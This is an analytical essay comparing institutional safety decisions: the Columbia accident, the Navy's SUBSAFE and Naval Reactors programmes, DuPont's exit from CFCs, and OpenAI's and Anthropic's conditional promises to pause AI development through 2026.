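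Columbia flew the second of those missions. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of foam hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model tested on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large. The model predicted a hole deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted the prediction because Crater usually exaggerated the damage from small pieces.

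The engineers wanted photographs to settle the question, and the Defense Department had telescopes and satellites that might be able to take them. Staff made three requests. In one, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, asked his managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The Defense Department had begun looking for suitable equipment when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the search stopped. The engineers learned that they needed a "mandatory" reason for the pictures, but they could not show that they had one without the pictures. As with Challenger, engineers had to prove the danger before they could get a pause.

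Ham had told the team that not much could be done about damage during the flight, though nobody had studied whether that was true. Ham had read the argument for continuing to fly after the October foam loss and told a superior that it "was lousy then and still is". According to the board, Ham was by then thinking mostly about whether the next mission would be delayed.

The engineers were less united than those at Thiokol had been. By 26 January their own analysis had found no threat to the flight, and Rocha accepted it, although most of them still wanted the photographs. The board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like those the booster engineers had written before 1986. The managers therefore had no clear warning to overrule, but they turned down an easy way to find out whether the shuttle was in danger. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia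 broke up over Texas.

The board concluded that the causes of the organisational failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its schedule and costs, but they also controlled its safety requirements and could waive them. The programme tracked 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The board also blamed the White House and Congress, because the programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade while its launch schedule continued.

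This only partly supports the conflict hypothesis. NASA grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, when it found faulty wiring or cracks in a part whose failure would clearly have destroyed the vehicle. Its managers could stop launches for a danger they recognised, but found this much harder when they had already decided to accept the danger.

### Who can hold back a submarine

In April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving tests off Massachusetts, killing all 129 people aboard. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. Two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it. Existing submarines could not dive to their full depth until they were independently recertified.

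Under SUBSAFE, the manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot change or waive a safety requirement alone. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, two other bodies must agree, and neither is responsible for delivering the submarine on time. One has final authority over the technical requirements, and the other checks whether the shipyards and the programme have complied. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a congressional committee, shows that his office held the technical authority at the time. Congress had applied a similar idea to nuclear power in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Navy separated the roles within one organisation.

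The Navy also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to dive. They must produce records of measurements, tests and inspections that somebody else can check, and an engineer's confidence does not count as evidence. A submarine either meets SUBSAFE's fixed standards or fails them, and the Navy rarely grants waivers. Under such a system, Thiokol would have had to show that the joint was safe at 26°F, but it had not tested a complete joint anywhere near that temperature.

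Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, controls the nuclear reactors on ships and submarines, from research and design to disposal. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to see most deadlines pass and many superiors leave. Contractors must put their technical recommendations in formal letters that other experts have reviewed. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to present the opposing case itself, whereas a NASA manager in 1986 took silence on a telephone call as agreement.

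Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident. NASA had no comparable training based on its own disasters. Some of its senior managers eventually attended the 143rd presentation of the Navy's course.

### The Navy's record

By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). When an accident has not happened in *n* trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. For the Navy, that is less than one accident in about 1,800 reactor-years, provided conditions stay the same. By the same year, the space shuttle had lost two crews in 113 flights.

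SUBSAFE's record is also good, though harder to measure. A U.S. Navy history of the Thresher lists four peacetime accidents between 1925 and 1941 that killed 132 people. The Navy lost another nuclear submarine, USS Scorpion, in 1968, five years after SUBSAFE began. But according to DVIDS, the American military's media service, the Navy has never lost a submarine that SUBSAFE had certified, which implies that the Scorpion was not certified.

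A simple comparison of losses before and after 1963 would give SUBSAFE too much credit. In two of the four earlier accidents another ship rammed the submarine, and SUBSAFE's rules on pipes and hulls would not have prevented that. Submarines and their navigation have also improved for other reasons. Cox (2018) notes in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that even the number of losses depends on whether one includes submarines that sank before entering service, or that the Navy later raised and used again.

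### Whether NASA could copy the Navy

The Navy's job may simply be easier to make safe. It builds many similar submarines and operates them for decades, so its engineers know how they normally behave. NASA had a few shuttles, flew them a few times a year and regularly met new problems. A submarine awaiting certification can still be useful in shallower water, but a shuttle has no equivalent limited use. SUBSAFE was also fairly well protected from budget cuts. The board acknowledged that the organisations differed in size, complexity and mission, but said little about how much these differences mattered.

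This objection explains why NASA had more surprises than the Navy, but not the two accidents very well. O-ring damage and falling foam had been happening for years before they caused deaths. In both cases the equipment did not meet its original specification, and a body that controlled waivers and had no launch date to meet could have insisted on an answer.

The board's third example also weakens the objection, because it came from spaceflight. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, independently checks the US Air Force's rockets and certifies in writing that each is ready to launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets with this check and 14.6% for commercial ones. Some of the gap may come from older designs or larger budgets, but the gap still suggests that independent checks can work on rockets as well as submarines.

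Supporters of high-reliability theory think that good design, training and management can prevent disasters even with very dangerous technology. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, sided with normal accident theory, which holds that some complex systems will eventually fail however well people run them. Extra safeguards can even make things worse, because they add parts that interact in ways nobody expected. The board used both theories. It thought NASA should act as if it could prevent every accident, but warned against blind faith in additional layers of protection.

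If Sagan is right, the Navy's long safe record is less reassuring than the calculation above suggests, because success can change the conditions that produced it. NASA had 87 safe flights between its two accidents and grew more confident with each. The Navy is aware of this danger, and NAVSEA quotes a lecture on submarine safety which warns that people become complacent and "you get another tragedy". SUBSAFE's advantage is that a complacent manager still needs signatures from two other people.

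### NASA's independent technical authority

The board wanted NASA to create a similar body, an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements. Only the authority could waive them. It would also check that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power addressed a weakness that preceded both accidents. Marshall had stopped logging O-ring damage as an anomaly before 1986, and shuttle managers had done much the same with foam in 2002. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

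This was one of 29 recommendations. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that NASA had to carry out 15 of them before flying again, and that the board doubted renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity, and outside reviewers judged that it had met 12 of the 15. When Discovery launched in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank. NASA paused flights again and redesigned that part. The new arrangements had not prevented the foam loss, but this time NASA did not treat a safe landing as proof that the foam was harmless. It flew the shuttle until 2011 without losing another crew.

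NASA faced a harder decision with Starliner, a crew capsule built by Boeing, because Boeing thought the capsule was safe. NASA and Boeing launched it in June 2024 with a small helium leak that they had judged acceptable. More leaks appeared in flight, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station. That August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and its two astronauts waited until March 2025 to return in a SpaceX capsule.

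NASA launched Starliner with a known fault, as it had done on earlier flights, but its decision about the return reversed what had happened with Thiokol. This time NASA, the customer, was the cautious one, and it did not make anyone prove that the capsule would fail. Caution was also much easier because NASA had another way to bring the crew home. Starliner landed safely without the astronauts, so they would probably have survived the trip, but NASA could not have known that when it decided.

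## DuPont's exit from chlorofluorocarbons

In March 1988 DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making them. It had promised in the mid-1970s to do so if the evidence showed they were harmful, then argued for more than ten years that the evidence fell short. DuPont redirected its laboratories and plants to substitutes, which it expected to be profitable.

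Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do not burn, have low toxicity and cost little to make, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronic circuits. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up to the stratosphere before breaking down and releasing chlorine. The chlorine would turn ozone into oxygen without being used up, so a single atom could destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and losing it would cause more skin cancer and crop damage.

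In 1985 DuPont had half of the American CFC market and 27% of the world market, according to Smith (1998). Its CFC sales of about $600 million a year were only 2% of the company's revenue, and they earned little profit. In the early 1980s, after-tax operating income from CFCs was about 3% of sales, which would be some $18 million a year on sales of $600 million.

### The promise and the aerosol ban

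In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss where CFCs went after their release, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Nineteen companies then set up a joint programme that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories.

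DuPont was much less open-minded once there was an answer it disliked. In 1974 Raymond McCarthy, a vice-president, told Congress that the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative", as Multinational Monitor (1990) reports. DuPont also told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible data showed that they could not be used without a threat to health. It repeated the promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, this time referring to "reputable evidence". About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. DuPont did not define reputable evidence or name anyone outside the company to judge it.

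DuPont asked politicians to wait two or three years for better science. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company also warned of the cost of acting too soon, estimating that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

Consumers turned away from CFC sprays before regulators acted. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC sprays in 1975 and others followed. In March 1978 American agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants, with some exceptions. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, and American factories could make far more CFCs than they could sell, which kept prices low. Most European governments refused to copy the ban, so DuPont's European rivals continued to sell CFCs for sprays. DuPont concluded that any further limits should be international.

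### How DuPont dropped its work on substitutes

By 1980 DuPont had identified several possible substitutes, though they were costly and some were toxic. Estimates of what it spent on them in the late 1970s differ. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) gives $15 million, which fits Smith's figure of $3 million to $4 million a year. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) gives about $70 million for the same period, but may include a wider range of work.

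In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which united producers and their business customers. As Linden explains, small businesses in every congressional district could influence politicians more than a few chemical companies could. Ronald Reagan's election as president that November made new rules unlikely anyway. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

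Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, remembered this differently. In a 1994 interview (Heckert and Bohning, *Richard E. Heckert*), he said that DuPont had been working on alternatives throughout. Smith, Linden, and Maxwell and Briscoe all contradict him, and Heckert had once written that substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more.

Part of the case for waiting depended on CFC production staying flat, and DuPont's representatives assured scientists and officials that the market was "mature". When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in 1984 that it was growing, a DuPont manager called his figures scandalously wrong. Production was rising by about 7% a year. DuPont officials maintained that they had not known until 1986 that the market would grow, when EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies. One manager explained that the market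 looked flat if one smoothed the data from 1980 to 1983, a period that included a deep recession.

This is hard to accept from the world's largest producer, which had helped set up the industry's system for reporting production. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the assurances, later called them lies. Even if they were an honest mistake, DuPont was supplying some of the evidence it would use to judge its own promise.

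### From a limit to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had predicted such a rapid loss, and its cause was still in dispute. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began calculating how growing CFC production would affect the ozone layer. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their advice to support a limit on CFCs.

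In its public statement that September, DuPont said there was no immediate hazard at current emissions but that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" while research continued. It supported an international agreement and said that companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years with the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had provided. DuPont had often presented the lack of substitutes as a technical problem, but it now described the problem as largely commercial.

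DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the move away from CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required most industrial countries to freeze CFC production at its 1986 level by 1989 and halve it by 1998. DuPont supported the treaty but still argued that the science justified a limit but not an immediate cut.

On 22 February 1988 three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that Heckert replied on 4 March, repeating the promise but adding that the science did not yet show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". In mid-March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over much of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry.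 He and Steed immediately recommended curtailing production, and within a week senior managers had agreed to end it. DuPont announced the decision on 24 March but gave no date for ending production.

### Evidence, regulation or profit

Heckert always said that DuPont had followed the science, and the timing supports him. In 1986 the company defended its caution by citing measurements that showed no persistent change in the world's ozone over 20 years. The panel's results, which covered heavily populated areas, contradicted this. DuPont also acted before its regulator. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, did not call for going beyond the Montreal Protocol until September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

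But the evidence had been strong for months. In autumn 1987 research aircraft found a reactive form of chlorine in the Antarctic ozone hole, which tied the ozone loss closely to chemicals like CFCs. The following March, Heckert still refused to stop production. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had already settled the commercial question in 1986, when they began moving towards substitutes.

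Regulation better explains that earlier change. DuPont expected substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and few customers would pay this while anyone still sold the originals. If DuPont had stopped alone, its rivals could have taken over its sales, with little benefit to the ozone layer. A treaty that also bound European producers largely removed this problem. DuPont's managers also worried about American regulation, to which the treaty was a milder alternative. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up, and Steed thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

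DuPont's spending fits this explanation. Smith found that its research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, rose to the company's average only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. Falkner reports that DuPont committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, the largest effort of any company at the time.

The Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut, so it cannot fully explain DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs. But DuPont's managers expected governments to tighten the treaty after the Ozone Trends Panel's report. The vice-president for external affairs also warned them that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and wanted DuPont to get the credit.

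DuPont also hoped to profit from substitutes. These were difficult to make, so only a few large companies could compete, and prices would be higher. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Smith dates the expiry of the patents on DuPont's main CFCs to the 1940s. For those CFCs, this rules out the claim by some sceptics that chemical companies invented the ozone problem because their patents were about to expire.

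Profit from CFC substitutes was far from certain in 1988. DuPont's main replacement refrigerant was at least five years from the market, and its rivals were working on substitutes too. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. If profit alone had driven the company, it should also have campaigned for a worldwide ban in 1980, when it published its list of possible substitutes. It campaigned against regulation instead, probably because it saw little chance that European governments would agree to a ban.

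DuPont could therefore expect to profit only if there was regulation, and the ozone hole made regulation politically possible. These two factors explain why DuPont accepted limits in 1986. The panel's report best explains why it moved to a complete phase-out in March 1988.

The case gives moderate support to the outside-authority hypothesis. No government had ordered DuPont to end production, but the company already faced one set of rules and expected stricter ones. Structural inertia should have been weak, as at Armscor, because CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business. DuPont also had the chemists and engineers to develop replacements, as the shared-capacity hypothesis predicts, though for years it had used its lobbying skill to defend CFCs.

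### What became of the substitutes

DuPont invested in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone than chlorofluorocarbons, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. By 1993 it had spent more than $500 million developing a full range of alternatives.

Falkner notes that scientists warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might prove unacceptable, but producers expanded their output anyway. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and in 1990 it urged Congress not to restrict them too soon, again arguing that nothing else was ready. Congress nevertheless set limits that year, and in 1992 governments added HCFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

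HFCs do almost no damage to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them, a policy that DuPont had by then supported. The market for substitutes was smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs and similar compounds replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15% of their uses.

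The change was still a large improvement. CFCs are themselves strong greenhouse gases, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. The same researchers expect the chlorine and bromine that attack ozone to return to their pre-1980 level around the middle of this century. But redirection also gave DuPont a new product with its own harms and a new reason to resist regulation.

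DuPont took several years to stop making CFCs. In 1991 it brought its final date forward to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It later planned to stop by the end of 1994 but continued into 1995, saying that the American government had asked it to. Smith considers this a breach of the original promise. The criticism is partly fair, since DuPont's promise made no exception for customers who still needed CFCs. However, many owners of cars and refrigerators needed them for repairs, and DuPont had already cut its production for sale by about three-quarters since 1986.

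### What the promise was worth

In the 1970s the promise mainly helped DuPont. It made the company look responsible while it asked Congress to delay, and it required no action as long as DuPont found the evidence inadequate. Between 1978 and 1988 manufacturers around the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs. DuPont could not have prevented most of that production by stopping alone, but it had also lobbied against the rules that would have bound everyone.

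A federal task force had set a better condition in 1975, when it recommended restricting CFCs if a study by the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the task force's assessment. That left the judgement to a body that did not sell CFCs. An outside judge might not have stopped DuPont much sooner, because the academy's estimates of the damage fell in the early 1980s. But DuPont would have found it harder to dismiss the aircraft measurements of 1987, and the judge could have checked what the company said about its market. AI companies have since made conditional promises too, often keeping much of the judgement to themselves.

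The promise had some force by 1988 because the senators could quote it. Heckert felt obliged to repeat it even as he refused to act, and after the panel's report he was publicly committed and had no good argument for delay. DuPont denied that the senators' letter had influenced its decision. But the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted that when company officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

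## AI companies' promises to stop, 2018 to early 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading AI developers, each promised to stop under certain conditions. In 2018 OpenAI said it would stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to success. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Like DuPont, both companies kept the right to judge whether the conditions applied. By early 2026 neither company had acted on its promise, and Anthropic had withdrawn its own.

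### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its charter of April 2018, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

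OpenAI's promise applied only if the rival was careful and ahead, so it did not risk letting a less careful company take OpenAI's place. It also gave OpenAI's staff other work to do. But OpenAI named nobody to judge the rival's values or prospects, and two companies with similar models can each believe they are ahead. The obvious candidate was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 after disagreements about safety and other matters, but OpenAI competed with it. At the start of 2026 the charter was still on OpenAI's website, so the promise formally stood, but OpenAI had never said that any rival met the condition.

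### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board also had the power to stop the company. In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm to raise money, capped its investors' profits and left the board in control. The directors' duty was to make AGI benefit humanity, and on paper they could end a project even if the investors lost everything. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

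On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

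OpenAI's directors had not ordered anyone to stop building AI. According to the company's summary of a law firm's later review, the episode resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors explained very little to the staff, who might have been more sympathetic to a board with evidence of danger. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

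Even so, a board that could not make a dismissal last a week would have struggled to enforce a halt. It had the legal authority, but Microsoft had the money and the computers, and the staff could take their knowledge there. When Truman's officials overruled Groves, nobody could move the Manhattan Project to another employer. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had left for Microsoft, the work would have continued under an owner with no such mission. The outside-authority hypothesis therefore needs qualifying, because an overseer's orders count for less when the builders can easily find another sponsor.

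In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must put the mission before shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. These arrangements made the power to stop more explicit and gave the attorneys general grounds to intervene. But the boards of the non-profit and the company share most of their members, investors now have more to lose from a halt, and the staff can still leave.

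### Delays before 2026

AI companies sometimes held back finished models. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, and spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2025 it postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, because it could not recall the model afterwards. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it only for safety research until releasing it in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In February 2025 Anthropic briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet while it checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

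Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The best example is the first Claude, because delaying its release may have lost Anthropic the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. But in all these cases the developers delayed a release and continued their research. A company that releases a model late loses some sales, whereas one that stops training new models may lose its place among the leaders.

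### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

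PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's AI outgrows the company's ability to follow the safety procedures.

Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace them to a footnote. The 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

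The policy did make Anthropic do things it might otherwise have put off. Anthropic (2026) credits it with the development of classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so it never had to pause for lack of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

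Anthropic also found the rules easy to relax. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before activating ASL-3 that same month.

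### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

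Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported still gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results persuaded few people.

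The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the levels loosely enough to pass, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Williams and Freund report another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Reaching a threshold could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Any rule that ties a large penalty to an organisation's own findings discourages it from noticing danger. Version 3.0 removed the penalty. The NASA and Navy cases suggest another solution, which is to have people with no schedule to meet make the finding.

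The argument from competition is strongest if rivals are close behind and less careful. But every developer can say this about the others, and if they all do, none will stop. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but point out that by Anthropic's own logic, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards but moved stronger measures, such as security against state-backed theft of its models, to the industry list, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

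The only two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which currently means models that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
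| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A delay for the first reason would end if a rival caught up, even if the model was no safer. Neither promise applies if one careless company is close behind. A delay for the second reason would require Anthropic to know a great deal about its competitors' unreleased models and precautions. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either reason applies.

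Anthropic also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not firm commitments. One was to be at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it achieved this in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but it published the standard it used.

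The other new documents are Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. They cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to continue. If their case for continuing depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

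Anthropic's chief executive is responsible for both the business and the final decision on risk, whereas the Navy separates safety from delivery. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer in November 2026, was one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

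### Amendments and the first threshold

Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. In April it made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Another April amendment strengthened outside scrutiny by allowing the trust to request reviews and requiring its approval of the reviewers. In the July version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover, but this does not oblige it to pause.

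Anthropic's July amendments guaranteed a complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. They also narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the pace of progress compared with what it would have been without them, but other causes of progress weakened enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because it intended the threshold to identify self-reinforcing progress.

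On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus and found that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. It had also added an admission that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it happened.

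Outside evaluators also found this question hard. In August Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of its evidence, including forecasts for future models.

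Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if it reached a similar threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Under the new one, it has to carry out security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and report the results. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models later that month.

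### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's commitments, and that by abandoning them the company made it harder for governments and other laboratories to trust it or to coordinate. He credits Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

Defenders of the change point to the exceptions, which always made the commitment conditional. This is a better defence of the 2024 policy than of the first one, which allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2023 because of the policy had good reason to expect the company to pause even if an ordinary competitor did not. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

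They nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought that if it had kept the rule and then used the exception, it would have been tempted to play down the danger of its own models. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they also argued that the old commitment had given Anthropic a stronger reason not to release a dangerous model, because doing so would have caused a scandal. A report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will probably cause less of a scandal.

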